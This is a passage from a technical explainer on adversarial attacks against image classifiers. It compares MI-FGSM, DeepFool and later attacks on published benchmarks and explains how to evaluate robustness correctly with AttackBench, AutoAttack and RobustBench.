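Wang and colleagues report higher averages of 30.3% for FGSM, 27.7% for I-FGSM and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Their averages include the surrogate, which I-FGSM fools on 99.6% of the images and FGSM on 49.2%. This makes I-FGSM look almost as good as FGSM at transfer, when it is seven percentage points worse with the surrogate excluded.

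MI-FGSM did better than I-FGSM on all twelve victim models and better than FGSM on eleven. The 2017 result therefore extends to vision transformers, which came later. But the advantage over I-FGSM was very small on two of the defences, at 0.9 points on the adversarially trained network and 1.2 points with randomised smoothing.

The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including those the network would have gotten wrong without an attack. Gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained network. The network probably mislabels most of that 39.7% anyway, so we can't tell much from the scores of about 40% about how often MI-FGSM fools it. The results don't list the error rates on unaltered images, which would settle this.

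DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then removes noise with a diffusion model, was the only victim model that FGSM fooled more often than MI-FGSM did. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, so perhaps more of its perturbation remains after denoising.

The benchmark does not show why momentum helps. Its step size is ε/T, as in the 2017 experiment, and Wang and colleagues do not report the perturbations' ℓ2 lengths, so the improvement could come from a better direction or from a longer perturbation.

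They do, however, allow a comparison between adding momentum and adding surrogates. Their baseline ensemble attack, which uses MI-FGSM by default, combined ResNet-50 with VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3. On the nine victim models that were not surrogates, the average success rate was 19.1% for I-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, 27.7% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone and 52.2% for the ensemble. Adding three surrogates raised the success rate almost three times as much as adding momentum did, which is another reason to be careful with the competition result.

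### Later attacks built on MI-FGSM

Many later attacks keep MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient and change how they compute each new gradient. Four of them show how far transfer from a single surrogate has improved:

| Attack | Printed average | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% |

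NI-FGSM uses Nesterov momentum. It computes the gradient at xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, a point further along in the direction of the accumulated gradient. Taken literally, this formula would give nearly the same attack as MI-FGSM, because dividing a gradient by its ℓ1 norm leaves entries with an average size of 1/150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Even after nine steps, the shift from xₜ would average no more than about 0.0001 grey levels. The benchmark's code presumably divides by the mean absolute value instead, as Torchattacks does, which makes the shift 150,528 times larger.

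VMI-FGSM adds a correction to the gradient, which Wang and colleagues call the gradient variance. It is the average gradient at random points near the image minus the gradient at the image. In their formula, the two gradients at the image cancel, so the attack accumulates the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Averaging should partly cancel peculiarities of the surrogate that change over short distances.

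PGN is the gradient penalty of Ge and colleagues, which steers the image toward flat regions of the loss. Differentiating the penalty requires second derivatives, and computing all of them for an image would be hopeless. PGN estimates the ones it needs from the difference between gradients at two nearby points. (Zhijin Ge, who led the work on PGN, is also an author of the benchmark.)

MEF also looks for flat regions. An inner search finds nearby images where the loss is low, and an outer step changes the image to raise the loss there. To save computation, the inner search reuses gradients from the outer step. MEF takes its sampling technique from the same line of work as NCS, Qiu and colleagues' attack. MEF had the highest average of all the gradient-based attacks. In a separate comparison, Tao and colleagues also found NCS highly competitive, and improved it with their adaptive matrix.

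Part of the improvement comes from more computation. MI-FGSM needs one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM, PGN and MEF need several. The benchmark gives every attack ten steps, regardless of how many gradients each step takes. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report this computation. MI-FGSM with the same number of gradients would be a fairer baseline, although it may benefit little from them, since extra steps do little to improve it.

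Newer attacks do not always outperform MI-FGSM. AI-FGTM, which replaces MI-FGSM's update with one based on Adam, averaged 31.0% without the surrogate, two points below MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM, which replaces the sign with an adaptive step size to restore convergence, averaged 34.9%, less than two points above MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong competitors.

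MI-FGSM is also the default base for most of the benchmark's other categories, including attacks that transform the image, replace the loss or modify the surrogate. One of these, DIM, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation and averaged 45.6% excluding the surrogate. The best image-transforming attack, OPS, averaged 90.4%. MI-FGSM is now weak on its own, but its update rule is still widely used. The benchmark does not rerun these attacks without momentum, so its results don't show how much they still depend on momentum.

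Targeted transfer remains much harder than untargeted transfer. With four surrogates and 300 steps, the baseline ensemble attack made each of the four transformers predict the chosen label on fewer than 1% of the images. Later targeted attacks do far better on undefended networks, but most still fail almost completely against the adversarially trained one.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

Wang and colleagues' tables do not include DeepFool, which aims for small perturbations rather than transfer. The 2025 version of *AttackBench* measures how well attacks find small perturbations. It tests 102 implementations of about 20 attacks with full access to the model, using the whole CIFAR-10 test set on five networks and 5,000 ImageNet images on four networks.

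Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. After that, the benchmark returns zero gradients, which stops the search. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some libraries return the last one even if an earlier one was smaller.

The benchmark runs each fixed-budget attack repeatedly, doubling the budget ε after a failure and halving it after a success, and then narrows the range by binary search. The repeated runs share the limit of 2,000 passes. This search turns FGSM into a kind of minimum-norm attack that looks for the smallest successful step in one direction.

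To score an attack on one network, the benchmark draws its robust accuracy as a function of ε. A stronger attack gives a curve with a smaller area beneath it. The reference is an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found. The optimality score is then

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the reference curve, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the budget at which the reference attack fools the network on every image. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero. The overall score is the average over the networks.

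For a network that classifies every original image correctly, the area is the average length of the perturbations, counting any longer than ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose the best known perturbations for three images have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds perturbations of lengths 1.5, 2.5 and 6. Then ε₀ = 3, and the attack's capped lengths add up to 7. The worst possible total is 9 and the best is 6, so the score is (9 − 7)/(9 − 6), or 67%.

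A score of 67% therefore does not mean that perturbations are a third too long. The scale also depends on the hardest image. If a fourth image needs a perturbation of length 30 and the attack finds it, ε₀ rises to 30 and the attack's score rises to 95%, although its other perturbations are no better. This effect can distort comparisons between networks, but not comparisons between attacks on the same network.

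### DeepFool's scores

Foolbox's version of DeepFool was among the worst performers on CIFAR-10. It averaged 40.6% in the ℓ2 norm and 46.8% in the ℓ∞ norm. FGSM with the search over ε scored 62.9% in the ℓ∞ norm, which seems to contradict the experiments in which DeepFool's perturbations were several times smaller than FGSM's. The scores for the individual networks, all with Foolbox code, explain most of this:

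| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | FGSM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 45.5% | 67.0% | 56.2% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 45.6% | 79.5% | 84.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9% | 38.6% | 0.9% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 35.9% | 59.7% | 60.3% |
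| Average | 40.6% | 38.2% | 46.8% | 62.9% |

On the undefended network, DeepFool beat FGSM in both norms. In the ℓ2 norm, for which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mainly designed it, DeepFool beat FGSM on four of the five networks. FGSM did better on average in the ℓ∞ norm, but nearly all of that lead comes from two defended networks.

DeepFool did worst on a network whose defence makes gradients misleading. In the ℓ2 norm, it found a perturbation for every image, but the perturbations were so large that its score was almost zero. One would expect this from a method that uses the gradient to decide how far to move. FGSM needs only a usable direction from the gradient because the search over ε sets the length. FAB, which also projects onto an estimated boundary, scored below 2% on this network in two of its three implementations, so the weakness probably comes from the projection and not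 from Foolbox's code.

I-FGSM, also called BIM, did much better than either. With the search over ε, it averaged 94.6% in the ℓ∞ norm, while DDN averaged 92.9% in the ℓ2 norm. DeepFool is a poor choice for finding the smallest perturbation when 2,000 passes are feasible.

DeepFool's advantage is that it needs few passes through the network. On the undefended network, the original DeepFool code scored 67.2% in the ℓ2 norm with an average of 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while DDN scored 98.0% with 1,000 of each. Foolbox's version of DeepFool also scored 67.2%, but with 81 forward and 80 backward passes. The ranking doesn't reward using fewer passes, and DeepFool has no way to use the passes left over.

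Some scores in the appendix cannot be right. On the undefended network, Torchattacks' version of APGD, an attack that adapts PGD's step size, made one forward pass and no backward passes. It "fooled" the network on 5.2% of the images, presumably the ones the network misclassifies anyway. Its score should be about zero by the definition above, but it is listed as 66.2%. Scores for implementations that mostly failed are therefore doubtful. DeepFool's scores are less doubtful because Foolbox's version succeeded on at least 91% of the images for every network.

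### One attack, several implementations

*AttackBench* runs each library with its default settings, and the results differ widely. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) version of DeepFool averaged 32.3% in the ℓ2 norm, eight points below Foolbox's. On the undefended network, it used 334 forward and 1,666 backward passes, reaching the limit of 2,000, and succeeded on only 78% of the images, so at least some of the gap comes from running out of passes. Torchattacks' version crashes if an image in a batch has a label number equal to the number of classes.

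Other attacks varied even more across implementations. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that APGD's optimality in the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the better implementations and 26% with ART's. The main difference was that ART restarts the attack five times by default and the others run it once, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

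On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm, while the version in AdvLib, another attack library, scored 97%. The two versions used different default loss functions. A tester who ran only the original code could have concluded that a network was robust when the attack was weak.

These gaps are larger than many of the differences between attacks that papers report. The benchmark tests code with default settings, so a low score may reflect a poor method, a bug or a default that does not suit a limit of 2,000 passes.

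### The leaders on ImageNet, and what the ranking leaves out

DDN ranked first on ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, although it had looked weak in the SuperDeepFool comparison. In the ℓ∞ norm, a variant of APGD that targets several classes in turn and keeps the best result ranked first with 99.2%, while I-FGSM with the search over ε scored 98%. DeepFool was not in the top five in either norm. The benchmark left out some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so it may not have tested DeepFool on ImageNet.

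Jérôme Rony and Antonio Emanuele Cinà, who helped create the benchmark, have a stake in its ranking. Rony co-invented DDN, and Cinà co-invented σ-zero, which ranks first among attacks that change as few pixel values as possible. Neither co-invented DeepFool, and the benchmark's common rules and public code make favouritism easier to detect.

*AttackBench* does not include MI-FGSM in its list of attacks. I-FGSM, the most similar attack on the list, scored high, which shows that sign steps without momentum can find small perturbations when a search chooses ε. Adding momentum might raise or lower that score. *AttackBench* notes that the best attacks used momentum or Adam only occasionally, and that none of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size, which MI-FGSM uses. The score measures how small a perturbation an attack can find on a known network, so even a high score would not show that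 MI-FGSM's images transfer to other networks.

The benchmark has an online leaderboard for new attacks. Some of its authors revised the method in July 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers*, their paper, keeps the optimality score under a new name but argues against ranking attacks one at a time, because an attack with a poor average may still find the smallest perturbation for some images. The revised method combines attacks and keeps the best result for each image. It distributes passes according to how much each attack improves the combined score, and some attacks receive only 100 or 200 passes instead of the maximum of 1,000.

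With 4,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences that were not used to build it. DeepFool needs little compute and would be easy to add to such an ensemble, but the published ones do not include it, so nobody has yet measured whether it finds anything that the other attacks miss.

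## Testing an ImageNet classifier with these attacks

### What each attack measures

A classifier's robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Nobody can try every perturbation on an ImageNet network, so testers run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack can miss a perturbation that works, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for those images.

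DeepFool and MI-FGSM can provide three different measurements:

- DeepFool on the tested model gives an upper bound on each image's distance to the decision boundary.
- MI-FGSM on the tested model gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at one ε.
- MI-FGSM on a surrogate gives the success rate of an attacker who has that particular surrogate and can neither inspect nor query the tested model.

A low transfer rate may only mean the surrogate was a poor choice. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding three surrogates nearly doubled MI-FGSM's average success rate. But if a transferred image fools the tested model within the budget, it still counts as an adversarial example and lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy.

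Suppose that a tester runs the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on five correctly classified images, and then MI-FGSM with ε = 4. The distances are in grey levels:

| Image | Length of DeepFool's perturbation | MI-FGSM at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Label changes |
| 2 | 1.1 | Label changes |
| 3 | 1.8 | Label changes |
| 4 | 3.5 | Label stays the same |
| 5 | 9.0 | Label changes |

DeepFool's distances give the robust accuracy at every ε. At ε = 1, only image 1 has a small enough perturbation, so robust accuracy is 80%. It is 40% at ε = 2, 20% at ε = 4 and zero from ε = 9. The median distance, 1.8, is the ε at which robust accuracy drops below 50%. *AttackBench* points out that a median or a success rate at one ε gives no information about robust accuracy at other values of ε.

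MI-FGSM also gives a robust accuracy of 20% at ε = 4, but the image that survives is image 4, whereas image 5 survives DeepFool. No image survives both attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is zero. Because MI-FGSM succeeds on image 5, it also lowers the upper bound on that image's distance, from 9 to 4.

### Setting up the test

The tester records the model's accuracy on a random sample of validation images, then attacks only the images the model classified correctly. The published accuracy under attack should be a share of the whole sample. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a Swin-L transformer that classifies 79.7% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under attack. The model therefore still classifies 78% of the attacked images correctly, but this figure should not be compared with another model's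 accuracy on the whole sample.

Preprocessing causes many mistakes in these tests. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, stress that a white-box attack must replicate the model's resizing and normalisation to get correct gradients. The simplest solution is to build normalisation into the model, so that the attack works on pixel values from 0 to 1. If a tester instead applies ε = 4/255 to standardised values, the real budget is only about 0.9/255, because the standard deviation is about 0.23, and the network looks much more robust than it is. Clipping standardised values to the range from 0 to 1 makes the network look less robust, because it replaces every darker-than-average value with the average, which can cause errors even without an attack.

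Measuring the size of the perturbations is a good way to check the set-up. *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Podder and Ghosh, 2024) reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 2.6 decibels for DeepFool on MNIST and 22.5 for FGSM, so DeepFool's perturbations were about ten times as large in root-mean-square (RMS) terms. DeepFool is meant to find small perturbations, so something probably went wrong, possibly because DeepFool received softmax probabilities instead of logits. In the same table, the undefended network kept 97.7% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also suggests that the test was faulty.

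The tester must also state the norm and ε. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is usually measured with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, while transfer experiments commonly use 16/255. ℓ∞ DeepFool is the natural choice for the 4/255 budget, but an ℓ2 perturbation also counts if it changes no pixel value by more than 4/255. Undefended networks usually have almost no robust accuracy at 4/255, so comparing them requires smaller budgets or DeepFool's whole curve.

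### Running the attacks

If DeepFool's perturbation is longer than ε, the tester can shrink it to ε and check the label again, which costs one forward pass.

The usual MI-FGSM settings, ten steps of ε/10 with a decay factor of μ = 1, come from transfer experiments and are a poor choice for a white-box test. Ten steps may be too few to maximize the loss, and strong momentum can make the image repeatedly overshoot a maximum. A more thorough test would use perhaps 100 steps, try several step sizes and values of μ, including 0, and add random starting points.

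For each image, the tester keeps the smallest perturbation that changed the label, regardless of which attack or step produced it. Saving the perturbed images, reloading them, and checking both the label and the norm catches many programming errors. Finally, the tester runs stronger attacks on the images whose labels did not change.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

A defence can make an attack fail by spoiling its gradients while leaving adversarial examples in place. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscation.

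Suppose a "defence" rounds both inputs to whole numbers before computing the two-input classifier from earlier sections, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The point (2, 1) still has f = 5, but the gradient there is zero because rounding is flat almost everywhere. MI-FGSM has no direction to follow and DeepFool has to divide by zero, so both fail at any perturbation budget.

The defence makes the classifier easier to fool. The point (1.49, 0.49) rounds to (1, 0), where f is −2 and the label is wrong. Reaching that point takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.51, compared with 0.714 without the defence. An attacker can find the point by treating the rounding as if its derivative were 1. The gradient of f is then (3, 4) again, and FGSM with ε = 0.51 succeeds.

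Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which gradient attacks fail, with a warning sign that software can check for each:

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use an approximate derivative for that part |
| Randomness or noise makes the gradient uninformative | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over the randomness |
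| The code discards a successful image | The last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Keep the best image |
| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or longer ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools a simplified copy but not the full model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
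| The attack gets stuck in a poor region of the loss | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third failure, discarding successful adversarial examples, in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DeepFool avoids it by stopping as soon as the label changes. The check for stopping too early uses the last ten steps, so it is useless for an MI-FGSM run of only ten steps. This is another reason to take more steps.

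In the check with an unlimited budget, the attack should always succeed, because the valid images include correctly classified examples of every other class. DeepFool has no budget, so running it is a version of this check. If it reaches its step limit without changing the label, or needs an enormous perturbation, the tester should suspect a fault in the attack before concluding that the model is robust.

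Transfer attacks are also a way to check whether a white-box attack worked. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything that an attacker with only a surrogate can do. If MI-FGSM examples made on a surrogate fool the tested model more often than examples made on the tested model itself, at the same ε, the white-box attack has failed.

When none of these signs appears, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Automatic checks can also miss known problems. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups with known gradient masking. With so few cases, the detector's true detection rate is very uncertain. The paper's main evaluation also used CIFAR-10 models, not ImageNet models.

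### Rounding to whole pixel values

The attacks produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole grey levels. If the original image has whole values, rounding removes every change smaller than half a level, so it restores the original image when ℓ∞ DeepFool's largest change is below half a level.

With ℓ2 DeepFool, some of the larger changes may remain after rounding. The RMS change on GoogLeNet was about 0.24 grey levels if the original paper measured raw pixel values. If the changes are normally distributed, about 4% of them exceed half a level and round to a full level, while the rest round to zero. In the linear approximation, the rounded perturbation closes only about 38% of the score gap, so the original label returns. DeepFool's 2% overshoot is far too small to prevent this.

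*DMS* (2024) measured the effect on ImageNet models. It did not test DeepFool, but Carlini and Wagner's attack also finds very small perturbations. The table shows success rates after converting the images to whole values in different ways:

| Model | Carlini and Wagner, rounded to nearest | Carlini and Wagner, rounded down | MI-FGSM, rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 24.6% | 82.0% | 86.8% |
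| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 79.0% | 88.7% |
| VGG-16 | 33.7% | 75.3% | 90.0% |

Rounding down weakens the attacks less than rounding to the nearest level because it enlarges some of the changes. If a pixel value falls from 120 to 119.9, rounding to the nearest level restores 120, but rounding down gives 119. Rounding down therefore turns small decreases into decreases of a full grey level and removes small increases. Rounding up does the reverse and gives similar success rates.

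The MI-FGSM results are harder to interpret because the paper gives a maximum perturbation of 0.3 without stating the pixel scale. At the usual ε = 16, rounding changes each pixel value by at most half a level, so it should rarely undo the attack.

The paper's own method rounds each value in the direction that raises the loss, then adjusts selected pixels if the attack still fails. This restores the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack to between 95% and 98%, but makes the perturbations larger. A tester can use the unrounded image to measure the distance to the decision boundary, but needs to test the saved image file before claiming that it fools the model.

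### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual stronger test. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- a targeted version of APGD with a loss based on differences between logits;
- a targeted version of FAB;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. It includes Square Attack mainly for models with misleading gradients.

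APGD is a form of PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. For an ℓ∞ budget, its update is

zₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

MI-FGSM takes the sign of its accumulated gradients, while APGD takes the sign of the current gradient and then adds a quarter of the previous move, so older steps quickly lose influence. APGD starts with a step size of α = 2ε, and when progress stalls, it halves α and returns to the best image so far. On the loss −|x| from an earlier section, where MI-FGSM never settles, these smaller steps would let APGD close in on the peak.

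The logit loss in its untargeted form is

−(z_y − max z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the true class's logit, the maximum is over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Like DeepFool's step, this ratio does not depend on the scale of the logits, so the loss avoids the vanishing gradients that can defeat attacks based on cross-entropy.

FAB builds on DeepFool's projection step. It projects both the current image and the original onto the linearised boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. When the label changes, FAB moves part of the way back toward the original and continues, keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

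### SuperDeepFool as a replacement for part of AutoAttack

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool and called the result AutoAttack++. They report that it is up to three times faster. Their test used six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Network | AutoAttack: robust accuracy | AutoAttack++: robust accuracy | Reduction in gradient computations |
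|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% | 82.1% | 2.1 times |
| R2 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 2.2 times |
| R3 | 63.4% | 62.2% | 2.9 times |
| R4 | 67.6% | 68.4% | 1.3 times |
| R5 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 1.4 times |
| R6 | 67.6% | 63.4% | 1.4 times |

Over all six networks, the number of gradient computations fell by a factor of 1.8, so "up to three times" describes the best case. The accuracy figures are also puzzling. The gaps between SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD for R5 and R6 are about four percentage points, or 40 images in 1,000, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the two attacks fool the same images except for a handful out of 1,000.

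On R4, the new version failed on some images where AutoAttack had succeeded. A safer variant runs SuperDeepFool first and keeps all four original attacks, so it can't lose any of their successes. In the paper's tests, it was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack. Those tests did not cover ImageNet or the ℓ∞ norm, so they don't show how much time either variant would save at the usual ImageNet setting.

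### RobustBench and the current ImageNet leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that AutoAttack had lowered the reported robustness of almost every defence in an earlier large study. AutoAttack remains the benchmark's standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

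Developers may tune defences to a standard test. RobustBench therefore welcomes adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one specific defence, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. It generally excludes models with random outputs or zero gradients, because a fixed set of attacks is least reliable on them.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026. The ImageNet track, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, had 30 models with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%. The top model, MeanSparse Swin-L, had an accuracy of 78.8% on unaltered images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. The newest entries were from 2024, so there may be stronger models that nobody has submitted.

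Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. On average, the 30 robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks with the same architecture. This gap is a reason to publish accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images.

Reznik and colleagues provide figures for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 images, again with ε = 4/255:

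| Model | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD with 100 steps overestimated every model's robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. The error was largest for ResNet-101, so a ranking based on PGD alone could be wrong when two models have similar robust accuracy.

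It is unclear from the table whether transformers are more robust. ViT-B/16 did better than ResNet-101, but it has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on a longer schedule. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are about the same size, and the gap between them is 2.2 points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. *AMGAA*, a paper on attacking vision transformers, describes their supposed advantage as controversial.

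A high robust accuracy also does not mean that a model classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these four models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to separate it from another model, as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. These images were not small alterations of photographs, so robust accuracy at 4/255 doesn't measure performance on them.

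### Conclusions from recent studies

Recent studies have used DeepFool and MI-FGSM to compare models, but some of these comparisons are unsound. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared a normally trained network with seven self-supervised ones, which had learned from unlabelled images. Their ImageNet tests included a universal attack based on DeepFool, and they used MI-FGSM on object detectors. They conclude that the self-supervised networks are consistently more robust on ImageNet.

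Their own averages don't support "consistently". Under attack, the supervised ResNet-50 averaged 34.5% accuracy, while three of the seven self-supervised networks averaged less: DINO (34.2%), SwAV (32.6%) and SimCLR (32.1%). SwAV also lost a larger percentage of its original accuracy than the supervised network did, and DINO lost about the same percentage.

Averaging over attacks is the more basic problem. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy under a weak attack and model B keeps 40%, but a strong attack with the same budget reduces both to zero. Their averages are 30% and 20%, yet both have a robust accuracy of zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced some of the networks in this study to about 0%. The averages may show which networks better resist weak or universal attacks, but not which would withstand a capable attacker with full access.

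*Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (journal version 2025) tested eleven classifiers with a targeted form of DeepFool and reports that AlexNet and a vision transformer showed commendable robustness. But a large perturbation is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because the attack may have missed a smaller one that would also have worked.

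The attack also continues until the network assigns the target class a chosen minimum probability, so the size of the perturbation depends on the network's confidence as well as its robustness. In the two-input example, DeepFool needs a perturbation of length 1 to reach the boundary and 1.59 to give the wrong class a probability of 95%. Dividing the logits by ten leaves the boundary and every predicted label unchanged, but reaching 95% then takes a length of 6.89. A network could therefore look more robust in this test just because it is less confident. To compare robustness, the tester should measure the distance at which the label changes and check the result with other attacks.
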